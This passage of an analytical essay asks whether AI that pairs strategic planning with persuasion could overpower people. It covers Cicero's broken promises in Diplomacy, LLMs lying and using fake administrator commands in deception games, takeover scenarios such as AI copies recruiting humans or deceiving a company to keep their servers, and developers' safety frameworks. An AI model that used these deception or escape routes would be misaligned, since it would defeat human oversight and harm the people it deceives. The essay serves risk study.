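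Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it promised England anything. The cause might instead be that Cicero's planner supplied only its orders for the current turn, while a model that imitated human players filled in the later turns. If the promise to England was about a later turn, nothing tied it to what Cicero would do. The promise would then have been empty rather than a calculated trap, but it misled England either way. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend is easier to explain. It had learned to write from people's messages, and its plans covered only military orders, so it had no way to check a statement about its private life.

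These cases matter for premise 5, that existing checks would not stop a dangerous AI, because comparing each of an AI's statements with its current plan would not show whether the AI would keep its word.

### Whether planning or talk won the games

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. The three used Cicero's full language ability in 60 games and could send only messages about moves in another 60. In the remaining 60, they sent random messages from old games, which looked like negotiation but rarely fitted the situation. All the copies had the same planner, so any difference between the conditions would come from the messages.

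The messages made hardly any difference. The best condition, in which the copies discussed only moves, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. Playing France, the strongest country, added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia, which ranked in the middle.

This doesn't show how well Cicero can influence people. A copy of Cicero is hard to persuade because its planner rejects proposals that don't serve its interests. Two copies also calculate the same way, so each may anticipate the other's best move without exchanging messages.

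Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with human players, who knew that some of their opponents were AI. Cicero won 20, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 places. If every place had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games, and its chance of winning 20 or more would have been about 1 in 100, so it probably did play better than these people. Its lead varied greatly by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and humans with 1.0, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

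To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if a player then switched to a move someone else had suggested. They also used software to detect broken promises.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
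| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Humans were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other humans. They also broke promises more often, which partly supports Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest, though not Lewis's claim that it would never betray an ally. But the figures for broken promises are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed betrayals of general alliances in which the players hadn't mentioned a particular move.

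Cicero may have persuaded fewer people partly because they distrusted it. By the end of a game, players were fairly good at telling which opponents were AI. They suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages but only 7.1 per cent of those from other humans. Meta's league players, who had no such warning, might have been easier to persuade. Neither set of games included a silent version of Cicero playing against people who could talk to each other, so nobody knows how many points Cicero's messages won from humans.

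Strategic skill therefore seems to account for most of Cicero's success. The results give only limited support to premise 3, that the two abilities strengthen each other. Planning improved Cicero's messages, but there is little sign that the messages made its plans more successful. Cicero's language model was tiny by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Later models are far more persuasive, so the same planner might gain much more from one of them.

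Among human players, negotiation is correlated with success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked for eight tactics in messages from human games, including building rapport, apologising and discussing moves. Players who used any of them tended to gain more supply centres that year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. Negotiation may not have caused the gains, however, since players who are already winning may have more offers to make and more people who want to talk to them.

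### Language models in Diplomacy since Cicero

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model they tested play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. They also had two of the best players, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, play without messages. In those games, o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2 on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and quick victories. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

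Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, diplomacy held back the better strategist, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. However, a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the change in o3's lead could easily be due to chance.

In a smaller set of games, four of the models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises, as judged by another language model. Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because the models tested often gave orders that the rules didn't allow. The researchers' instructions also made a large difference. When they told Devstral-Small to play aggressively, it won nine games out of ten as France, up from three.

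A separate test put a model in charge of Turkey, which every other country regarded as an enemy. The model had one round of negotiation to improve relations, using a method the researchers chose. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator improved relations more than twice as much as the best of these methods. The other countries were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and a person would be unlikely to obey such a command. The test therefore shows how an AI might manipulate other AI systems, but not how it might manipulate people.

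### Games that reward lying

In Werewolf, some players are secretly wolves who kill a villager each night, and by day everyone argues about whom to vote out. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7 per cent of its games in a tournament that the French start-up Foaster.ai ran between language models. Each game had six players, two of them wolves, according to Foaster's own account, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*.

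Models have improved quickly at Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated game of this kind. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The best player was GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It is rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, so it should win about 92 per cent of games between them.

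In one game, GPT-6 Astra's evil team combined planning and deception effectively. Its leader, the Demon, pretended to be an Investigator, a good character who gets clues about who is evil. An evil teammate whose power would still work after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them later confirmed that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and won. Like the AI adviser who lies about a politician's colleague, it had first earned trust by being right about something others could check. But Patel chose this game because it was impressive, and the players the Demon fooled were copies of Claude Opus 5.5 rather than people.

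Other studies found that deception made less difference. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors try to kill the crew of a spaceship without being caught. The impostors were usually vague and seldom told outright lies, and their deception rarely helped them win. How much the players talked didn't predict which side would win. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, a much older model than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not apply to current systems.

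Even newer models can reveal their hidden roles through what they say. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Other language models guessed from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf or an ordinary villager, and were right 61 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The study didn't check which statements were lies, so the clues may reflect the wolves' different aims and knowledge rather than lying itself.

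Models also seem to have trouble making deals with each other. In Ricci (2026), *Age of LLM*, pairs of models fought 54 small wars in which each side could see only part of the map. They exchanged 1,804 messages but accepted only three of 46 proposed ceasefires and one of 14 peace offers. The peace offer succeeded because DeepSeek V4 Pro bluffed that it had the 25 units of uranium it needed for a nuclear attack, when it had 24. Its opponent was far behind and accepted a draw. DeepSeek's strong position made the lie believable, which is a small example of strategic skill helping persuasion. The refusals were often sensible, since a ceasefire didn't prevent a nuclear attack and gave the enemy time to prepare one.

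In most of these games, a player who lies never meets the deceived players again. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes repeated games of Avalon, another game of secret roles, in which AI players remember earlier games and can form reputations. Repeated play is closer to politics or business, where someone who breaks a promise may need the same people's help next year.

### The one later test with human opponents

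Of the studies since 2025 described here, only one had AI play against people. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) built GRAIL, an AI that plays the game Avalon. In their six-player version, four good players try to complete quests, and two evil players secretly try to make the quests fail. The good players don't know who is evil, so they have to decide whom to trust.

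Like Cicero, GRAIL does most of its reasoning outside its language model. A statistical model estimates how likely each player is to be evil from the teams they join, the votes and the quest results. The language model reads the conversation, suggests whether to raise or lower each estimate, and writes GRAIL's messages.

A simple puzzle shows why the separate calculation helps. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and so do Carol and Dave. Each pair must include at least one evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be good. Smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong. In the answer the researchers quote, the model gave every player a 50 per cent chance of being evil.

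In the study with people, three copies of GRAIL and one human formed the good team against two human opponents, who didn't know that any of the players were AI. The good team won 10 of 15 games. When OpenAI's o4-mini replaced GRAIL, the good team won 4 of 15. With so few games, the difference could still be luck (p = 0.054). The people were novices, and the study had no all-human teams for comparison, so the result doesn't show that GRAIL plays better than a person.

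Rahimirad and colleagues also tested the two parts of GRAIL separately, in games against other AI systems. When GRAIL used its statistical model without information from the conversation, it won 75 per cent of its games, even with the smallest language model writing the messages. When it relied on the language model's judgement alone, it did much worse with smaller models. The full system did best. Conversation had a greater effect on GRAIL's estimates of who was evil in the games with people.

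GRAIL's success, like Cicero's, seems to come mostly from calculation. People rated its comments more helpful than human players' comments, but the researchers say it often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively. It also plays only on the good side, so its games test how well an AI can detect human deception, not how well it can deceive people. Human opponents were harder to read than AI ones, which left GRAIL less certain about who was evil.

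## Whether both abilities together would be enough to overpower people

Even if an AI were better than any person at both planning and persuasion, whether it could overpower people would still depend on its goals, its resources and who opposed it.

The answer also depends on what "overpower" means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do many different things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. People usually expect AI to seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal, but this reasoning is about power-to. Bales notes that people don't automatically lose anything when an AI gains that kind of power, so the argument is incomplete.

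Bales describes three things that could happen to people if it did go wrong. An AI might control their actions illegitimately (domination), leave them unable to build decent everyday lives (incapacitation), or end humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation (disenfranchisement). A persuasive AI could also shape what people want and believe, which would be less visible. People would still make the decisions, but they would make the ones the AI preferred. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

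### Capability and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. Growing capabilities give an AI power, and that power then takes control away from people. Those who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving a powerful AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop very capable systems from gaining much power.

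Knowing what to do doesn't give an AI the power to do it. Power also takes resources, a position from which to use them, and usually somebody's permission. An AI that drafts a hospital's letters might know exactly how to run the hospital, but it can't move money or dismiss the director unless someone gives it access.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to limit AI systems, most of them borrowed from older kinds of engineering. The principle of least privilege gives each system only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Designers can also make actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose to a competitor that skipped the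 step.

But people set those limits and can change them, and a persuasive AI could give an administrator a convincing reason to widen its access. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore weaker if AI is superhumanly persuasive. Limits would be most likely to survive if several people had to agree to change them, especially if those people didn't all rely on the same AI for advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has done well at less important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This process would catch a clumsy system, but a good strategist with hidden aims would behave well at every stage and earn more trust with each success. Narayanan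 and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, which a fraud victim can't do with a con artist, and they can use AI to help. The argument therefore depends on developers still being able to detect deception as systems get better at it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to help, and cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is public and easy to trace to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products caused and companies had less reason to be careful. Bad strategic advice is more like social media, because its harm is also hard to trace. They also leave military AI out of their analysis,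 although an AI advising generals would need fewer further steps to do great harm than one advising a shoe company.

### Cats and emus

Cegłowski's talk on the website Idle Words makes a cruder case that intelligence is not power. It describes Hawking's cat, which no argument could move, and then Einstein's. Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly and muscular, could try to push a reluctant cat into its carrier. But he would then be relying on brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might resist him quite well. An AI with a robot body might have the same trouble with people.

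Cegłowski extends the point to groups with the example of emus. He says they avoided pitched battles with Australian soldiers, scattered and disappeared into the landscape.

Both examples leave out the helpers that a persuasive AI could recruit. Hawking couldn't persuade the cat, but he could have persuaded another person to pick it up. The emus survived the soldiers, but Australians later had more success with bounties and fences, and emus have never had any influence over where people plant wheat. Humanity could likewise be too scattered to wipe out and still lose its influence over the future, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. The emu example does show that a cleverer side can choose a bad plan and that its first attempt can fail, which matters a great deal if the attempt was supposed to be secret.

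Cegłowski also suggests a defence against persuasion. Suppose people in robes come to the door and argue, irrefutably, that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who judges only the arguments will join them, but someone who also considers the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison will decide that this is a cult, however good the arguments are. People can protect themselves against an AI in the same way, by refusing certain requests whatever reasons it gives. This works best when a request looks strange, and it would not have helped the politician whose trusted AI lied about an adviser, because nothing about that report looked unusual.

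### Whether power is too hard to seize

One objection is that power is like an efficient market, so somebody would already have taken any easy route to it. If AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for influence and each might end up with less. Alternatively, the few organisations that own the most powerful computers might gain far more influence than everyone else.

Dictators have sometimes seized power, mostly during wars or economic collapse. Their success shows that it can be done, though most attempts may still fail. AI could itself cause a crisis, for example by putting large numbers of people out of work.

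The objection also assumes that societies notice a threat in time. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, new rules made trading pause when prices moved too sharply. This shows that societies can adapt, but the rules came after the crash, and societies can learn this way only when they can recover from the harm, as the economy did.

Early warning signs may not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, compares such a takeover with a civil war. Civil wars usually come with some warnings, but people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. Karnofsky would expect AI systems with hostile aims to mostly behave well until they saw such a chance.

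### Rival systems and AI-assisted defenders

An AI that tried to seize power would probably not be the only capable one. Other companies and governments would have their own systems, which people could use to check its claims, look for its accomplices or plan a response. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attack. Bales adds that even less sophisticated AI systems could help people by reducing the hostile AI's advantage over them.

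One AI system has already helped undo another's persuasion. ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he could break the internet's encryption, and he stopped believing it after he asked Google's Gemini. But this depended on Brooks deciding to ask. A defender's AI can find a software flaw without anyone's cooperation, but it can't correct a person's false belief unless that person consults it.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems wouldn't protect people if the systems had different aims from humans and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI compared with that of humans, not on the number of rival systems. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret pact of this kind. But it is a large assumption that AI systems would work together against humans. Bales says this depends on whether they can reason well enough to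 cooperate, whether humans have anything to offer an AI that sides with them, and whether AI systems can make deals with each other more reliably than with people. The language models in Ricci's small war games rarely agreed to ceasefires, though often for sensible reasons.

### A system that still needs people

An AI that relies on humans for electricity, repairs and new chips would seem to have little to gain by turning on them. Bales develops this idea by arguing that a weak AI couldn't take control of people, while a very strong one might not bother, because it could do everything better itself and would have little to fear from them. An AI would have a reason to control people only if it were strong enough to do so but still needed their labour or feared their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone". If the zone exists, AI that improves gradually will probably pass through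 it. But it may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be able to do without them. Bales warns that people still wouldn't be safe in that case, because a very strong AI might change the world drastically and, no longer needing people, would have one less reason to avoid harming them.

Even inside the zone, force may not be the AI's best choice. Countries often get more from trading with their neighbours than from invading them, because wars are expensive and the attacker can lose. An AI that used force would also give people a reason to switch it off. Bales therefore thinks an AI might prefer to pay for what it needs, and paid work could leave people free to build good lives.

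Persuasion makes this less comforting. Force is difficult to use because people resist it, and an AI could avoid that resistance by persuading them to agree with its plan. It could keep buying electricity and chips while encouraging its suppliers to build the robots that would eventually replace them. Bales himself mentions that AI might use economic pressure and social manipulation to gain power over people without force. Dependence on human labour then gives an AI a reason to wait, which gives people time. It protects them permanently only if they use that time to notice what is happening, or if the AI never wanted to get rid of them.

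### Chess with missing pieces

Chess provides a way to measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, describes playing with odds against Stockfish 14, a program rated about 3550. In an ordinary game, titotal's chance of winning would have been less than one in a million.

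The blogger titotal won nine out of ten games against the chess engine Stockfish when it played without its queen, by avoiding terrible mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Exchanges increase the human's relative lead and leave Stockfish with less to attack with. By the usual count, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, the human starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent. Stockfish won about half the games when it played without two bishops, and it won or drew about fifty in a row without one rook before titotal beat it. The blogger concluded that humans could defeat a much cleverer AI if their resources were great enough.

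The chess program Stockfish is not designed for games in which it starts with fewer pieces than a human opponent. A reader of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* explains that it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it misses most chances to set problems for a human. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play without certain pieces against strong but fallible opponents. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake.

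*Search-contempt (2025)* explains that these versions of Leela improved as they examined more positions, but only up to a point, which was about 800 positions per move when Leela played without its queen. Beyond that, Leela started to play like an ordinary program, which is worse at this kind of chess. A new search method removed the problem and added about 150 rating points against humans online. Part of Leela's strength when it is short of pieces therefore comes from a good model of how people make mistakes. A persuader also needs such a model, which gives some support to premise 3, that the two abilities strengthen each other.

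The results against strong players are striking. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports two matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The other results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game. In the classical games, the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed.

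| What Leela gave up | Speed | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Classical | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Its queen, for the opponent's knight | Blitz | International master Felix Xie | Won 32–25 |
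| Its queen, for the opponent's knight | Blitz | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 20–14 |

Everyone who beat the chess engine Leela in classical-speed games that it started without a rook played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. Kaufman, who helps run the Leela project, estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against it at that speed when it lacks a rook, and about 2600 when it lacks a knight, levels that few people in the world reach.

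Speed greatly affects AI's advantage over people. When the chess engine Leela started without a rook, its results against humans were about 600 rating points better in blitz than in classical games. In the persuasion experiments, AI lost its lead over champion debaters when it had to write at human speed. A rule that a decision must take a week may therefore protect people better than having someone cleverer make the decision.

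The online results may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning lose interest or choose a harder setting, while those who keep losing go on playing. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace. These problems are less likely in the Jerusalem games because they offered prize money for wins and draws.

There is still a limit to the handicap Leela can overcome. In a comment on the same data, someone who had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela when it had no bishops or knights, after several attempts and about 40 minutes. So Leela can lose to nearly anyone when it starts with half its pieces. But starting without a rook, which once looked like a hopeless disadvantage, now makes for a fair game only against a master. An estimate of how many resources would keep people safe would therefore have been too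 low if it was based on titotal's results.

According to titotal, the chess experiment reveals very little about what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with AI. The real world offers secrets, new technology and many more possible strategies, all of which favour the cleverer side. But people might have the world's armies, and the AI might still need their electricity and servers. titotal remarks that it is hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm". One reader replies that an intelligent AI would not reveal itself while people could still fire the missile. If that is right, people's advantage in resources would help only if they discovered the AI early.

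Chess pieces also never change sides, so Leela has to win with the pieces it has left. In politics or business, people can switch sides and bring the resources they control. An AI that begins with almost nothing could gain a great deal by persuading the right ally, and a good strategist would know whom to approach. Because the chess results measure only strategic skill, they may understate how large a disadvantage an AI with both abilities could overcome.

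### Whether an AI would want power

Whether an AI could overpower people matters only if it would try to. Bales summarises why some people expect that it would. Developers will probably build systems that choose actions to reach goals, because such systems are useful, or training may produce them unintentionally. Money, computing power and influence help with most goals, and having more of them usually helps more. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI's goals include respect for people. On this view, an AI would seek power because power is useful, and would harm people who got in the way even if it didn't hate them.

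Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He is sceptical of parts of the argument and expects people to take precautions. Much depends on how broad a system's goals are. An AI that must advise on a single share purchase within the next minute gains nothing by taking over a government, but one that must make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, might benefit from doing so. Bales considers it an open question whether systems will develop such broad goals.

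Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists three reasons why people expect superhuman AI to pursue goals: goal-directed systems are valuable, training may create them by accident, and some theoretical arguments suggest that a partly goal-directed system will become more so over time. Grace answers that "goal-directedness" is a vague idea, so a system could be goal-directed in a useful sense but not in a dangerous one. She adds that an AI's goals might differ from people's without being fundamentally opposed to them. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work deals with some of her points and that stating the argument slightly differently avoids the others. They think current methods for giving AI good aims are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

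Grace's point about vagueness applies to an AI with superhuman strategic skill, because that skill already involves pursuing a goal against opposition. But the goal can be someone else's and end with the task. A program that plans an election campaign when asked, and stops when the campaign is over, has the skill without any lasting goal of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can predict. The comparison is fair, but a speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and astronomers were right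 to keep measuring.

Cegłowski grants that an AI could be extraordinarily persuasive but doubts that it would be ambitious. He imagines that it might merely "use its powers of hyperpersuasion to get us to bring it brownies". This shows that great ability doesn't imply a wish to conquer. However, companies select AI systems that work hard at the tasks they are given, so an idle one would probably never reach the market.

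### When the motive belongs to people

The risk of misuse doesn't depend on any of these arguments, because the people who direct the AI supply the motive. Bales mentions that a group of people could use AI to disempower everyone else, but sets this possibility aside to discuss AI takeover.

Several of the other objections also become weaker. An operator may already have money, staff and an official position, so the AI doesn't have to acquire them. The operator will also give the AI access, so it doesn't need to trick anyone into doing so. Inspecting the system for hidden aims would find none. Narayanan and Kapoor show how hard it is to stop misuse by restricting the AI. A system asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, because only the person who combines the steps knows the purpose. They would rather strengthen the recipients'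 defences, such as email filters and staff training.

A would-be dictator who used such an AI would still face ambitious rivals, many with equally good AI. Dictators have also always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse their orders, though a more persuasive message might win some of them over. Even if the dictator succeeded, a human rather than an AI would hold power over other people, and that human could die, lose interest or make a mistake.

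### Whether numbers could replace both abilities

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superhuman at anything. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training it would take far more computing power than running it, so its developers could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times the workforce of Google. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies, until there were billions of copies. These figures indicate only a rough scale, because they come from a 2022 estimate based on the assumption that such a system would arrive in about 2036.

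If this argument is right, neither superhuman strategy nor superhuman persuasion is necessary, and the combination looks less important. A large group of competent workers with a common purpose would be dangerous for the same reason a hostile country is. The argument depends on the AI copies coordinating against people, which Karnofsky assumes in order to ask what would happen next.

Persuasion could still play a part in Karnofsky's scenario. The copies need property where people can't switch off their computers. He suggests that they might recruit humans to rent it, using manipulation, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. They might also take over a company's servers and make it look as if they were still working for the company, which would require hacking and careful deception but no recruits.

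Large numbers of AIs help most with work that doesn't have to be hidden, such as earning money or doing research. They are less useful for a secret plan, because each attempt to recruit someone could expose it. If the chance of exposure were one in a million per attempt, a million independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing the plan. Hundreds of millions of ordinary persuaders who approached people at random would almost certainly give themselves away, but a few very persuasive ones who knew whom to ask might not. Combining strategic skill with persuasiveness therefore matters most while people can still stop an AI, and numbers matter more once it no longer has to hide.

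## How AI developers and regulators treat the two abilities

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. These frameworks mostly cover strategic skill and persuasion separately. They treat manipulation as something people might use an AI for, and planning as part of the risk that an AI escapes human control. An AI that used both planning and persuasion to pursue its own aims would fall partly under each category.

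### OpenAI

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. It defined the highest level of concern as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

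- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars
- nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could put it right

OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but didn't say which ones it fails. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI content. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk.

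The last two criteria are probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. Propagandists and fraudsters were at work long before 2021, and the opinion changes in experiments mostly faded within months. But an action can have lasting effects even if the opinion that led to it fades. If an AI talks an official into giving it control of a power grid, the official may later regret the decision but be unable to undo the damage.

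OpenAI also keeps a second list, of capabilities that need more research. A capability qualifies if it could undermine the safeguards against other risks, even if it doesn't cause harm directly. Persuasion is not on this list either, although it seems to qualify. A group of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and senior management accepts or rejects the advice. A model that could persuade these people would weaken every safeguard that depended on their judgement.

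One entry on the second list combines the two abilities. "Long-range Autonomy" means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering is tricking people into giving access or information. If a model has this ability and also reaches a high level in one of the tracked categories, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards against misalignment. A model that could gain power only by influencing people, without reaching that level in weapons, hacking or AI research, would not trigger the requirement.

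That gap may matter little for today's strongest models, which are also good at hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its model Astra might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. The company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security. The announcement did not mention persuasion.

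OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company complies with European and Californian law, does cover harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

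Monitoring works well for detecting an influence operation, because the operator has to send many messages and may leave a pattern. It is much less useful for detecting when a trusted AI adviser misleads the politician, since one misleading report among hundreds of good ones leaves no obvious pattern.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

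The current version is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts as people interact with it, and if this is reasonably likely to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't list these contexts. Google, too, calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

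Google requires a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that reaches the threshold. It recommends only moderate security against theft of the model, reasoning that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. In April it also introduced lower thresholds, for significant but less than severe harm, in two other areas but not for manipulation.

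Because Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, it requires these safeguards only for release outside the company. Yet some of the people a misaligned AI would have most reason to persuade work at the company. Google covers internal use under misalignment, where a lower threshold applies to models that understand their situation and can get round basic oversight. That threshold concerns reasoning and stealth, and its definition doesn't mention persuasion, though talking a supervisor into switching off the oversight might count as getting round it.

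Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy for a third reason. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The February 2026 version still has no threshold for persuasion, but it has a category for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of pursuing goals by subterfuge. This category is closer to the worry about a trusted adviser than a test of eloquence would be, because it takes into account the position people have given the AI.

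| Developer | Where persuasion or manipulation appears | Where planning appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own framework | Only as social engineering within long-range autonomy | Long-range autonomy, a research category |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Harmful manipulation, with no tiers | Loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation, under misuse | Stealth and situational awareness, under misalignment |
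| Anthropic | No threshold | Opportunities for sabotage |

### What European law requires

The four risks in OpenAI's compliance document are those named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Signatories must analyse each of the four risks, evaluate their models, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

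The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Because it includes decision-makers, the Code's definition fits the safety argument better than OpenAI's, whose examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. The Code also calls for companies to set measurable tiers for the risks it names, which OpenAI has not yet done for manipulation.

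In the Code, strategic skill falls mainly under a different risk, loss of control. The Code doesn't list the combination of the two risks as a separate risk, though a company can still study scenarios that involve both.

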